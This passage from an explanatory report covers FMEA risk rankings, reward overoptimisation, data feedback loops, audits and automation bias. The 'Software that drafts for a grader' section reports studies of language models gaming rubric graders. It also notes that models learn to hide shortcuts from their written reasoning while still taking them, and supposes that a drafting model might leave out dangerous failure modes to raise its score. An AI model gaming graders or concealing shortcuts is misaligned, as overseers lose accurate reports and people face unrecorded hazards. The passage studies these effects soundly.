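The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Near the start, the first term dominates and the true reward rises. Later the second term, the loss, offsets this gain while the proxy's score keeps rising. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the true reward is back where it started. The researchers chose this curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to 60,000.

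Gao and colleagues point out that regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors can't explain a fall in the true reward because, as explained above, the true reward still rises when only half of a gain in the score is real. Either their proxies' errors weren't normally distributed, or another Goodhart effect contributed to the fall. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak true reward. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

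The models in that study are old, but later work has found the same pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it for reinforcement learning, best-of-*n* selection and methods without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer a question that Gao and colleagues had left open, namely how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They prove that the true gain is at most

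σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons in the training data, σ the spread of true quality and *p* the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The reasoning behind the second limit is simple. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and give no information about any others. The best anyone can do is to pick the best of the relevant ones among those, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

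Experiments supported the formula. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers tuned best-of-*n* separately for each proxy to find the peak reward. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward with clean labels, and about 95% when random noise had changed a third of the labels. The experiments used only best-of-*n* and an idealised substitute for training, not reinforcement learning.

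Protection against overoptimisation therefore grows very slowly with the amount of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the attainable gain by about 40%. If the same law held for worksheets, which these experiments did not test, ten times as many claims as CLAAS had would raise the gain by about 15%. A firm that modestly increased its data and then let software search far more widely would go past the peak.

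### How people get a number below the limit

Many firms require action on every failure mode with an RPN above a fixed limit, often 100 or 125. Carl Carlson, who teaches FMEA, advises against this in Accendo Reliability's *Prioritizing risk for corrective actions in an FMEA*, warning that it easily becomes a "numbers game". If management makes exceeding the limit unpleasant enough, teams and suppliers can understate the three ratings until their product, the RPN, falls below it. A contributor to the practitioners' forum Benchmark Six Sigma writes that a limit may lead people to spend too much time reducing the number. The training firm Quality-One warns on its rating tables that no RPN makes action mandatory or excuses a team from it.

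Detection is the easiest rating to lower without justification. The crooked window seal is rated 5-5-8, which gives an RPN of 200. To get the RPN below 100 through severity alone, the team would have to rate a wet car as a 2. An occurrence rating of 2 would conflict with the number of complaints. But the team can get a detection rating of 3 just by describing the inspector's quick look more favorably, such as "visual check of every door against a written standard". This lowers the RPN to 75, although the seals leak as often as before and just as many leaking seals reach the customer.

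Lowering the detection rating has less effect under Action Priority, because its table gives detection the least weight. A team can still try to move a failure mode from high to medium, or from medium to low, by looking for the rating that is easiest to dispute.

Scores can drift downward even when everyone is honest, because teams naturally reopen the ratings that would cause work and leave the others alone. Suppose a failure mode's correct score is one standard deviation above the limit, and each discussion produces an honest score with independent random error. One discussion has a 16% chance of giving a score below the limit. If the team holds up to five discussions and stops as soon as a score is below the limit, the chance rises to 58%.

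Engineers can learn which inputs a ranking model responds to and adjust them to lower the score, even though they can't wear the model down in an argument and it has no budget to protect. As Hennessy and Goodhart showed, they have most reason to manipulate the inputs with the largest weights. If "automatic" in the description of a check lowers the predicted detection rating, engineers will start using the word in more worksheets. If the ranking model is a language model, an engineer can also try thirty wordings in a few minutes, which no human review team would tolerate.

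No one knows how common any of this is. The claim that teams game RPN limits comes from practitioners' reports, not from counts of RPNs in real worksheets. A cluster of scores just under a limit of 100 would not be enough to show gaming, because more combinations of ratings fall just below 100 than just above it. Of the 1,000 possible combinations, 78 give an RPN from 80 to 99 and only 42 give one from 100 to 119, so even a team that chose its ratings at random would have nearly twice as many scores in the lower range. A fair test would compare the same kind of worksheet before and after a firm introduced the limit, or at firms with different limits. It would also examine detection ratings separately, since shading should appear there first.

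Carlson suggests that an RPN limit, if a firm has one at all, should trigger a closer review instead of a compulsory action. That makes an honest high score less burdensome, but it doesn't remove the incentive to lower the score, because a closer review is work too.

### Software that drafts for a grader

One language model can now write the worksheet and another can score it. Firms may then keep the draft with the best score, or train the drafting model on the scores. Either practice optimizes for the score far more strongly than a team of engineers would.

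In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a close parallel. They trained a language model to answer medical and scientific questions. A grading model checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged were met. The researchers compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three much better models, not used in training, checked the graders' verdicts.

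With the weak grader, the reward rose steeply while the panel's score soon levelled off. The researchers took the criteria on which an answer had gained credit since the previous checkpoint and measured what share of that credit all three panel models rejected. That share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. On a separate medical benchmark, the trained model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the share of rejected credit stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

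The graders gave undeserved credit in three ways, which were about equally common and would be easy to reproduce in a worksheet. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, as would happen if a rule required testing every door and storing the result, and the entry mentioned only the test. They assumed things the answer had not stated, such as that a failed test stops the line. They also accepted something on the right topic in place of what was required, such as a look at the seal instead of a water test. Both graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

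Even with the strong grader, the panel in the medical run preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when it judged without them. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues present this imbalance as a plausible but unproven explanation.

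It is easy to check that an entry in an FMEA worksheet names a cause, a control, a person and a deadline, but hard to check that the control works. A drafting model trained on the easy checks would probably write fuller entries whether or not they were true. If its reward also depended on low risk scores, the simplest way to increase that reward would be to leave out the most dangerous failure modes. A grader that scores only the failure modes listed would rate the shorter worksheet higher.

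Penalising people or models for what they write down can also lead them to hide problems. If training penalises a language model for the shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning, the model can learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them. A supplier who pays a penalty for every high RPN in a worksheet similarly has a reason to stop recording high RPNs.

### Remedies and their limits

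The simplest remedy is to optimise less. A team that compares five or ten designs optimises very little, and in all the calculations above it ends up with a safer product. Software that tries thousands of variants is a much greater concern. Because the harm comes with the size of the search, a firm can limit how many variants the software may score, or restrict it to designs that resemble those in the training data, which would have ruled out the 12 mm seal.

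Early stopping does the same thing during a search or a training run, but it requires knowing when to stop. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence worked much like stopping early. The penalty did not raise the true reward available at a given divergence, though they suspected that this depended on their settings. The proxy's score does not show when to stop. In Mahmoud's runs with the weak grader, it was still at or near its highest when training ended, long after the panel's score had peaked.

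A second measure can give the warning if nobody optimises against it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then compare how probable those answers are with and without the criteria. The difference shrinks as the model learns the criteria during training. The measure tracked the panel's score in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. For design software, the second measure could be a physical test or a simulation that the software can't query. Another model trained on the same worksheets would be a poor choice because it would share their label bias.

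Ensembles use several models at once. Suppose two ranking models each misread one design in a thousand, and the firm uses the more pessimistic of their two scores. If they misread designs independently, both will misread the same design only once in a million. Among a thousand designs, the chance that at least one is misread without being caught falls from 63% with one model to 0.1% with two. But models trained on the same archive tend to fail on the same blank fields or unfamiliar parts, in which case the second model adds little. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation, though the title of one says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

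An uncertainty penalty is a softer version of the same idea. The software adds to the risk score wherever the models disagree or have seen few similar cases, so a design must be both low-scoring and familiar to be chosen. This should work well against extremal Goodhart, because models usually disagree most outside the range of their data. It does not correct errors that all the models share. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a grader's score into true quality, bias and random noise, much like the formula for expert scores used earlier, and describes reward hacking as optimisation that increases the bias term. If the models learned the same bias from the same experts, they would agree on the wrong scores, and the penalty would steer the search towards designs whose risk they all underestimate.

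Other methods change the grading criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the criteria and repairs them before training starts. A firm could do something similar by varying which parts of a worksheet its grader examines and adding criteria that penalise unsupported claims. Neither method can reward a drafting model for recording a hazard that no criterion mentions.

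## How a ranking changes the data used to retrain the model

A ranking can distort the next model's training data even if nobody tries to lower a score. The firm sends inspectors and repair money to the failure modes at the top. Inspectors record the defects they find there, and repairs prevent some failures. The records therefore depend partly on the product and partly on the previous ranking, and a model retrained on them can't easily separate the two effects.

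### Defects that nobody looked for

Suppose crooked seals and bent brush holders each affect 2% of doors in the electric-window factory. In the first year, inspectors check 600 doors for crooked seals and 400 for bent brush holders. They find more crooked seals, so the retrained model ranks that failure mode first, and a manager assigns all 1,000 inspections to it.

| Year | Seal inspections | Crooked seals found | Motor inspections | Bent brush holders found |
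|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 12 | 400 | 8 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

In the data, crooked seals have become much more common and bent brush holders have disappeared. The doors have not changed, and even the first year's difference between 12 and 8 came entirely from the inspection plan.

Counting defects per inspection would remove most of the distortion, since the rate is 2% wherever inspectors looked. But nobody inspected the brush holders in the second year, so they have no rate for that year, rather than a rate of 0%. If the database doesn't store the number of inspections, a failure mode that inspectors looked for and didn't find leaves the same record as one they never looked for.

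*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes are not a random sample. The judge may also have noticed something missing from the file. In the factory, an experienced inspector might choose to inspect a door because its motor sounds rough. If the database has no field for the sound, the inspected doors will have more defects than uninspected doors with identical records, and a model trained on them will overestimate the risk of the uninspected doors.

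A test on held-out records has the same weakness. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. *The Selective Labels Problem* offers a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being stricter than others. A factory could start with the records of an inspector who checks nearly every door. From those doors, the model would choose the same number that a more selective colleague checks, and the factory would compare how many defects each selection caught. This works only if both inspectors receive similar doors, and it can't help with a failure mode that neither of them looks for.

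### How a small lead grows

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues published the best-known analysis of this kind of feedback in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). They studied software that sends police where past records show the most crime and then adds the crimes the officers discover to those records.

They modelled it as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day, someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour. If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of each colour eventually settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls. A factory that started with 12 crooked seals and 8 bent brush holders, and assigned each new inspection this way, would eventually give the seals about 60% of its inspections on average,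 with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. More inspections would not move the share towards the correct 50%.

If the rates differ even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. With crime rates of 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends every visit to the second district. It correctly identifies which district has more crime but greatly overestimates the difference.

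Crimes that residents report limit this effect, because reports arrive whether or not an officer is present. In a factory, customer complaints do the same job. Suppose that two failure modes have true rates of 2% and 3%, so that an allocation in proportion to risk would give the first 40% of the inspections. Ensign's formula gives these long-run shares:

| Weight of complaints in the data | First failure mode's share of inspections |
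|---|---|
| Half | 35% |
| One tenth | 16% |
| None | 0% |

The formula assumes that complaints reflect the true rates, which is least likely for hidden failures. A driver soon notices water dripping into the car, but may not learn that the pinch sensor is unplugged until the window closes on somebody's hand.

The researchers also ran simulations for Oakland, California, using past police records and estimates of drug use. One district should have received 57% of the visits and another 43%. When the data included only crimes that officers discovered, the urn model sent every visit to the first district. PredPol, a commercial program that several American cities used, fluctuated widely and did not settle at the correct shares. The researchers corrected both models by discarding a larger share of the discovered crimes in districts that officers visited more often. For example, a district that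 gets 90% of the visits loses 90% of its new records. Discarding records this way has roughly the same effect as counting defects per inspection.

These results come from a mathematical proof and simulations about crime, so it is only an inference that runaway feedback also occurs in inspection records. A factory may be less prone to it if engineers set a minimum number of checks for every failure mode. Software that always sends inspectors to the top-ranked failure mode may make runaway feedback more likely than in the urn model, where the lower-ranked district still gets occasional visits.

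### Failures that repairs prevent

Records from later in the process can have the opposite bias. At CLAAS, the ranking affects what workers in Hungary look for, while many claims come from Germany. If the workers catch a top-ranked defect before shipping, there will be fewer claims about it, and a retrained model may rate its occurrence lower. The defect could then drop off the checklist and start reaching Germany again. Sader and colleagues did not follow the system long enough to show whether this happens.

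An occurrence rating normally accounts for existing preventive measures, so a low rating is correct as long as those measures continue. It is a mistake to attribute the low failure rate to the part itself when the measures produced it. Suppose the window factory adds a connector lock and unplugged sensors disappear from its records. A model that doesn't receive the lock as an input may learn that this type of sensor rarely causes problems, and then give it a low rating on a new door without the lock.

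Reliability engineers have studied this problem in sewer networks. *Sewer Deterioration Modeling with Condition Data Lacking Historical Records* (Egger, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2013) explains that when a city replaces a sewer pipe, it often overwrites the old pipe's record with the new one's. After a repair, the city likewise overwrites the pipe's earlier condition rating with a better one. The remaining data over-represent pipes that age slowly, so a model trained on them overestimates how long pipes last.

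Suppose that 30 of 100 old pipes are in poor condition and the city replaces 24 of them. Only 6 of the 76 old pipes still on record, or 8%, are then in poor condition, although 30% of the original 100 had deteriorated. Egger and colleagues corrected this bias by modelling deterioration and replacement together, and tested the method on simulated and real data. The correction depends on prior assumptions about how pipes age and how readily the city replaces them, because the surviving records contain too little information to determine both. *Extension of pipe failure models to consider the absence of data* takes a similar approach to water pipes and uses simulated data to show the bias and a successful correction.

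Of the effects discussed here, the loss of records through repair has the best support from reliability data. That data comes from cities that were replacing pipes for ordinary reasons, without a ranking model choosing which ones. FMEA worksheets may also lose records, since teams re-rate a failure mode after an action and may not keep the old rating.

Choosing where to inspect can also bias infrastructure data towards poor condition. In *Sewer Life Span Prediction*, Laakso, Kokkonen and colleagues (2019) used data from inspections that had targeted pipes in bad condition, and concluded that such data are more useful for finding other bad pipes than for predicting how the network will deteriorate. Replacing pipes makes a network look better than it is, but a firm that also targets its inspections can't assume that the two biases cancel.

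Even complete maintenance records may not show how dangerous a part would be without maintenance. For each part, the record contains only the time of failure or the time of service, whichever comes first. If a crew replaces 80 of 100 bearings and the other 20 fail, the record is the same whether the 80 would have failed the next day or lasted another ten years.

Statisticians can recover the distribution of *W*₁ if it is independent of *W*₂. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) rejects that assumption for maintenance, because crews usually have some idea of a machine's condition and step in when they expect trouble. It describes an alternative, that the chance of a crew catching a failure in advance doesn't depend on when the failure would have occurred. The 20 bearings that failed would then be representative of all 100. The alternative is plausible if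 every failing bearing makes the same noise beforehand, but not if bearings with a manufacturing fault fail early and without warning.

Medicine has a similar problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about predicting neurological recovery when treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes doctors can observe. For patients whose outcomes they can't observe, the study evaluates models against experts' guesses of what would have happened. A firm could likewise ask its engineers whether replaced bearings would have failed, but the labels would still be opinions and would carry any bias the engineers share.

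The better a maintenance programme works, the fewer critical failures it also leaves for its designers to study, according to Reliabilityweb's trade article *Reliability-Centered Maintenance and Enterprise Asset Management Systems (EAM)*. Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment*, describe a car-parts plant that analysed its laser-cutting process. At first, 4% of the failure modes had high priority and 29% medium. After the plant standardised its settings and improved its inspections, the team re-rated every one as low. The paper attributes this to real improvements, which may well be right, but a model trained only on the final worksheet would have no example of a high or medium priority. The plant's own system does not have this problem at present, because experts set the ratings and the language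 model only searches their entries and drafts reports. However, the paper proposes using production data to check occurrence and detection ratings in future.

### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of models that change the data they later learn from. They call a prediction performative if acting on it affects the outcome. Let θ stand for a model's settings, and let *D*(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. If ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the model's loss on a case *Z*, its performative risk is

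PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

Under repeated retraining, each new model minimises the loss on data from the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this settles on a single stable model if

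ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the smallest upward curvature of the loss around its minimum. Retraining converges if people react mildly enough to changes in the model.

Suppose that a failure mode would cause 10 failures per 1,000 machines without maintenance, and that each forecast failure leads the firm to do enough maintenance to prevent *k* failures. With a forecast of θ, the firm records 10 − *k*θ failures, and that number becomes the next forecast. For squared error, γ/β is 1, so the forecasts converge if *k* is below 1. With *k* = 0.5, the forecasts are 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on, approaching 6.67. With *k* = 1, they alternate between 10 and 0, because the firm prevents every failure one year, forecasts none for the next, does no maintenance, and has 10 failures.

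The stable forecast of 6.67 exactly matches the number of failures the firm will record, so the new data don't reveal a problem. But it is a third lower than the 10 failures that would occur without maintenance. A manager who mistook it for the hazard of the part itself could cancel the maintenance and get more failures than forecast.

The formal optimum isn't necessarily safe either. In one of Perdomo's examples, a model predicts the flip of a biased coin, and its prediction makes the coin more biased. With suitable numbers, the stable model predicts heads 62.5% of the time, which is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, although the true figure after its prediction is only 63.3%. Its average loss is still lower because its prediction makes the coin slightly easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions,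 but both are defined by prediction error, not by how many people get hurt.

The conditions for settling are also demanding. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeated retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of them fails. Neural networks usually fail the condition on curvature. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that including data from earlier versions of the model makes retraining settle in more cases. In the example with *k* = 1, if a firm averaged its last two years of records, its forecast would approach 5 instead of swinging between 10 and 0.

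These results assume that the firm observes all the outcomes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, drop that assumption and show that retraining only on observed cases can end as far from the stable model as the range of settings allows. Their proof uses a simple model that can raise its score for one type of case only by lowering it for another. All the cases have the same outcome, and 90% are of the second type. With complete data, the best model scores both types equally. But once a model scores the first type even slightly higher, the firm observes outcomes only for that type, and retraining widens the gap to its limit, even though the predictions have no effect on outcomes.

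Valdrighi and colleagues replace each missing label with a range of possible probabilities and train the model against the worst case in that range. This limits the error, though the limit rises with the share of unobserved cases and the width of the range. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label. The window factory could do something similar for the brush holders. Eight defects in 400 inspections are consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 4%, so the factory could plan for 4% in the second year instead of recording zero. The range should widen over time because nobody would notice if the rate changed.

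### Model scores that return as expert labels

A ranking model can also affect the labels directly. If an engineer accepts its suggested severity of 5, the worksheet records a 5 under the engineer's name. The next training run uses that 5 as an expert's judgement, although the engineer might have written 8 without the suggestion.

Suppose that the recorded rating lies between the model's suggestion *f* and the rating *e* that the engineer would have given alone:

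*y* = *af* + (1 − *a*)*e*.

With *a* = 0.8, a suggestion of 5 and an independent rating of 8 give a recorded rating of 5.6. The model appears to be off by 0.6 points, but the real disagreement is 3. If the firm retrains on the new ratings each year, the disagreement shrinks by a fifth each time, and after five rounds the model's suggestion is about 7. The model improves as long as engineers contribute some independent judgment, but slowly, and its measured accuracy is too high throughout. If they accept every suggestion (*a* = 1), the model never changes and appears perfect.

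Teams tend to question only the ratings that would create work, so retraining would probably correct overrated failure modes but not underrated ones, which are the more dangerous errors.

Language models can cause a further problem when they label historical records. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines what happens when a language model labels which cases have some feature and a researcher compares outcomes between the two groups. If 10% of the cases labelled as having the feature lack it, 10% of the others have it, and these errors are unrelated to the outcome, a real difference of 5 percentage points appears as 4. The errors can also be selective, meaning that mislabelled cases have different outcomes from correctly labelled ones. If a language model tends to overlook a risky part specifically in reports of serious failures, the part will look safer than it is, perhaps even safer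 than the alternatives.

A firm can limit the confusion by recording where each label came from. *Augur* (2026), which tests predictions of how people react to product and policy changes, discloses that one author set its fifty reference labels with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Those labels describe what happened according to public sources, so readers can check them. They can't check a severity rating this way if the failure never occurred, and an ordinary worksheet has no column for the model's original suggestion.

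None of the studies of ranking models discussed above followed a model through several rounds of retraining on ratings it had helped produce. This effect is therefore inferred from anchoring and automation bias, and its size in a real engineering department is unknown.

### New parts, suppliers and uses

The data also change for reasons unrelated to the ranking. A new supplier may use a softer rubber, or delivery companies may buy the car and open its windows a hundred times a day. Machine-learning researchers use the term concept drift for any change over time in what a model has to predict. Perdomo and colleagues treat changes that the model itself causes as a special case of concept drift.

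| Situation | Inspections | Defects found | Defects per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| More inspections, same product | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Same inspections, new supplier | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| No inspections, new supplier | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

The number of defects rises in the second and third rows, but only the new supplier has made the product worse. In the last row, the ranking hides an ordinary change that a few random inspections of low-ranked failure modes would reveal.

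The cause of drift matters because the usual response is to retrain on recent data. That is sensible after a change of supplier, when old records describe a part that the factory no longer installs. If the ranking caused the drift, recent records are the most distorted, and Khorsandi's results support keeping older data as well. A firm that doesn't know what caused the drift can't tell how much old data to keep.

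Perdomo's theory assumes that using the same model twice produces the same distribution of data. A factory could therefore test whether a new ranking changed its pattern of defects by going back to an earlier ranking and inspection plan for a few months. If the old pattern returned, the ranking probably caused the change. If it didn't, the parts, the suppliers or how the cars are used probably changed too. For a dangerous failure mode, comparing two plants that receive the same parts but follow different inspection plans would be safer, since neither would have to stop a check that works.

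## Independent review and audit of the ranking

Firms checked risk rankings long before models produced any scores. A reviewer may examine the worksheet, the factory or the way the team worked, and each reveals different faults.

### The worksheet and the shop floor

In an FMEA quality audit, an experienced engineer from outside the team reads the finished worksheet and questions the people who wrote it. The auditor checks that each rating matches the written scale and is supported by evidence, that each cause could produce the failure, and that every high-priority item has an action, an owner and a date. Such an audit can expose an occurrence rating that conflicts with the number of complaints, or ratings copied from an older worksheet. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, repeats the usual advice that teams should consult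 older worksheets but adapt the ratings to the new product. If a factory has changed its seal supplier but every seal rating is the same as last year's, the auditor has good reason to ask why.

In a reverse FMEA, people take the worksheet to the production line and test whether its controls work, which an auditor can't tell from a desk. At the window factory, they would deliberately leave a pinch sensor unplugged and send the door through the test station. They could also mix ten doors with crooked seals into the day's production and count how many the inspector finds. If the inspector finds three, the seal's detection rating should stay high, however well somebody has described the inspection. This makes a reverse FMEA the best of these checks against detection ratings that a team has argued down. The people on the line may also notice failure modes that nobody listed. However, a visit of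 a day or two reveals little about how often a rare failure occurs, and it can't test severity ratings because that would mean hurting someone.

Layered process audits are short, frequent checks in which managers at several levels, from shift supervisor to plant manager, confirm that workers follow the agreed process. They are good at finding lapsed controls, such as a test station that somebody switched off. The checklists usually concentrate on the highest-ranked items on the worksheet, so auditors may never check an underrated failure mode. A plant could correct for this by adding a few randomly chosen low-ranked items each month.

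### Confirmation measures in ISO 26262

Part 2 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) sets out three kinds of check on a car's electronic systems, called confirmation measures. A confirmation review examines one document, such as the HARA or the safety plan. A functional safety audit examines whether the project followed its planned process. A functional safety assessment evaluates whether the system is safe enough in the standard's sense.

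According to 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a guide from a Chinese publisher on car technology, only assessors judge whether the safety measures are suitable. Reviewers and auditors check whether the team developed them as the standard requires. But the guide also cites a 2018 requirement that reviewers check a document's correctness and adequacy, so a HARA reviewer can challenge a severity rating that looks wrong as well as a missing signature.

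The standard defines four degrees of independence for the people who carry out these checks:

| Degree | Who carries out the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is advisable but not compulsory; if it happens, a different person from the author does it |
| I1 | A different person from the author |
| I2 | Somebody from another team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Somebody from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

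The higher a system's ASIL, the more independent its reviewers must be. If a team rates a hazard too low and the reviewers of the HARA miss the mistake, the low ASIL reduces both the design work and the independence of later checks. Assessors may also use the results of earlier reviews and audits, so they can treat a mistake that the first reviewer missed as settled fact.

The standard also requires teams to validate the assumptions behind an ASIL, including those about what drivers can do. If a team assumed that most drivers could cope with a sudden loss of power steering, it can test that assumption with drivers on a test track. Such a test provides better evidence than another opinion, especially for controllability, the rating behind many of the language models' errors in SAFARI. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road-safety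 agency, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) also concluded that data from specially designed experiments could improve ratings of exposure and controllability.

### Rules that put severity first

Like the older automotive "legal zone", the rule in Carl Carlson's article for Accendo Reliability gives priority to every failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10. In his example worksheet for a bicycle brake cable, the team starts with a failure mode that has a severity of 10 and an RPN of 200, then moves to another that has a severity of 10 but an RPN of only 40.

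Van Eikema Hommes goes further and suggests using severity as the only measure of risk when no valid failure probabilities exist, as is usual for a new product. But severity alone can't distinguish a common deadly failure from a nearly impossible one. A car has so many potentially deadly failure modes that the team would still need some way to order them.

Action Priority is a compromise between severity-first review and the RPN. Barsalou condenses the official table, which runs over several pages, into one small matrix. It gives these results for the car-door worksheet:

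| Failure mode | S-O-D | RPN | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinch sensor left unplugged | 10-10-2 | 200 | High |
| Crooked seal | 5-5-8 | 200 | Medium |
| Bent brush holder | 6-4-6 | 144 | Low |
| Scratched switch panel | 2-7-3 | 42 | Low |

The sensor and the seal no longer tie. The team must act on a high priority or justify not acting. For a medium priority this is only a recommendation, and for a low priority the team may do nothing.

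A severity of 10 doesn't guarantee a high priority, however. If the occurrence rating is 1, the priority is low whatever the other two ratings are. It is also low if the occurrence rating is 2 or 3 and the detection rating is 4 or less. Of the 100 possible combinations of occurrence and detection for a severity of 10, 18 give a low priority. The change can also be abrupt:

| S-O-D | RPN | AP |
|---|---|---|
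| 10-4-4 | 160 | High |
| 10-3-4 | 120 | Low |

Lowering the occurrence rating from 4 to 3 reduces the risk priority number (RPN) by a quarter, but it can lower the action priority (AP) from high to low. Experts often disagree by a point about occurrence, and a model may learn to underrate it from records in which repairs prevented failures. A firm that uses AP therefore still needs someone to review every failure mode with a severity rating of 9 or 10.

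Some firms hope that AP will reduce their workload. Barsalou simulated 10,000 random combinations of ratings, of which 32% were high priority under AP and 51% had an RPN of at least 100. Acting only on high priorities would therefore take much less work than acting on every RPN of at least 100, but acting on medium priorities as well would save no work. Real ratings aren't random, so a firm would have to repeat the count on its own worksheets.

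### A comparison in nine cancer centres

Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, compared AP with the RPN on the same set of ratings. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario listed 63 ways a course of radiotherapy could go wrong. Each physicist first rated every failure mode alone. The group then discussed the ones they disagreed on most, and everyone could change their ratings. Detection remained the hardest rating to agree on, partly because the centres had different equipment and procedures.

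The traditional method classed a failure mode as high-risk if its RPN was in the top quarter or its severity was at least 8, while the AP method required a high or medium priority. In the main analysis, AP selected 7 failure modes. The traditional method selected the same 7 and another 23, and took more than twice as long. Rangel and colleagues prefer AP because they find it quicker and clearer, but they acknowledge that the results overlap partly because both methods use the same severity, occurrence and detection ratings.

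Of the 23 failure modes that AP left out, 16 had a severity of 8 or 9. One was a collision between the machine and a patient. Another was planning software failing to recalculate the machine's output after a doctor changes a treatment from 30 sessions to 8. The main analysis combined the highest severity rating that any physicist gave with the average detection rating and the lowest occurrence rating. An occurrence of 1 always means a low AP, so one physicist who thought an accident practically impossible could take it off the list, whatever the other eight thought. The physicists may still have been right that such accidents are very unlikely.

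The researchers also tried two other ways of combining the ratings:

| Ratings used | Selected by AP | Selected by RPN or severity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine physicists | 8 | 24 |
| Highest severity, occurrence and detection | 38 | 30 |
| Highest severity, lowest occurrence, average detection | 7 | 30 |

In Rangel and colleagues' counts, AP selected anywhere from 7 to 38 failure modes. The traditional counts varied less, partly because the top quarter of 63 items always contains about 16. This suggests that AP was more sensitive to variation in scoring, although Rangel and colleagues write that it appeared less sensitive. AP was more stable when the list changed, because the AP of a failure mode doesn't depend on what else is on the list. The boundary of the top quarter moved when the list shrank from 46 failure modes to 37, and again when it later grew to 63.

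The exercise can't show which selection was better, because nobody compared either one with real incidents. Rangel and colleagues recommend doing so.

### Whether a human reviewer catches the model's mistakes

Audits, confirmation reviews and severity-first rules rely on a person to reject wrong ratings. Automation bias makes that less certain when the rating comes from a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the software's interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

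Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Bias in the Loop*. They recruited participants online and showed them ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

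Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. Compared with the other half, they accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%). These two kinds of error may cancel out for emissions data, but in a safety analysis, accepting a rating that is too low usually does more harm than questioning one that is right. FMEA software would create the same imbalance if it asked for a reason only when an engineer changed the model's rating. It could instead ask for a reason whether the engineer changes the rating or accepts it.

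What kind of mistake it was mattered much more than the extra effort:

| Mistake in the suggested figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | about 77% |
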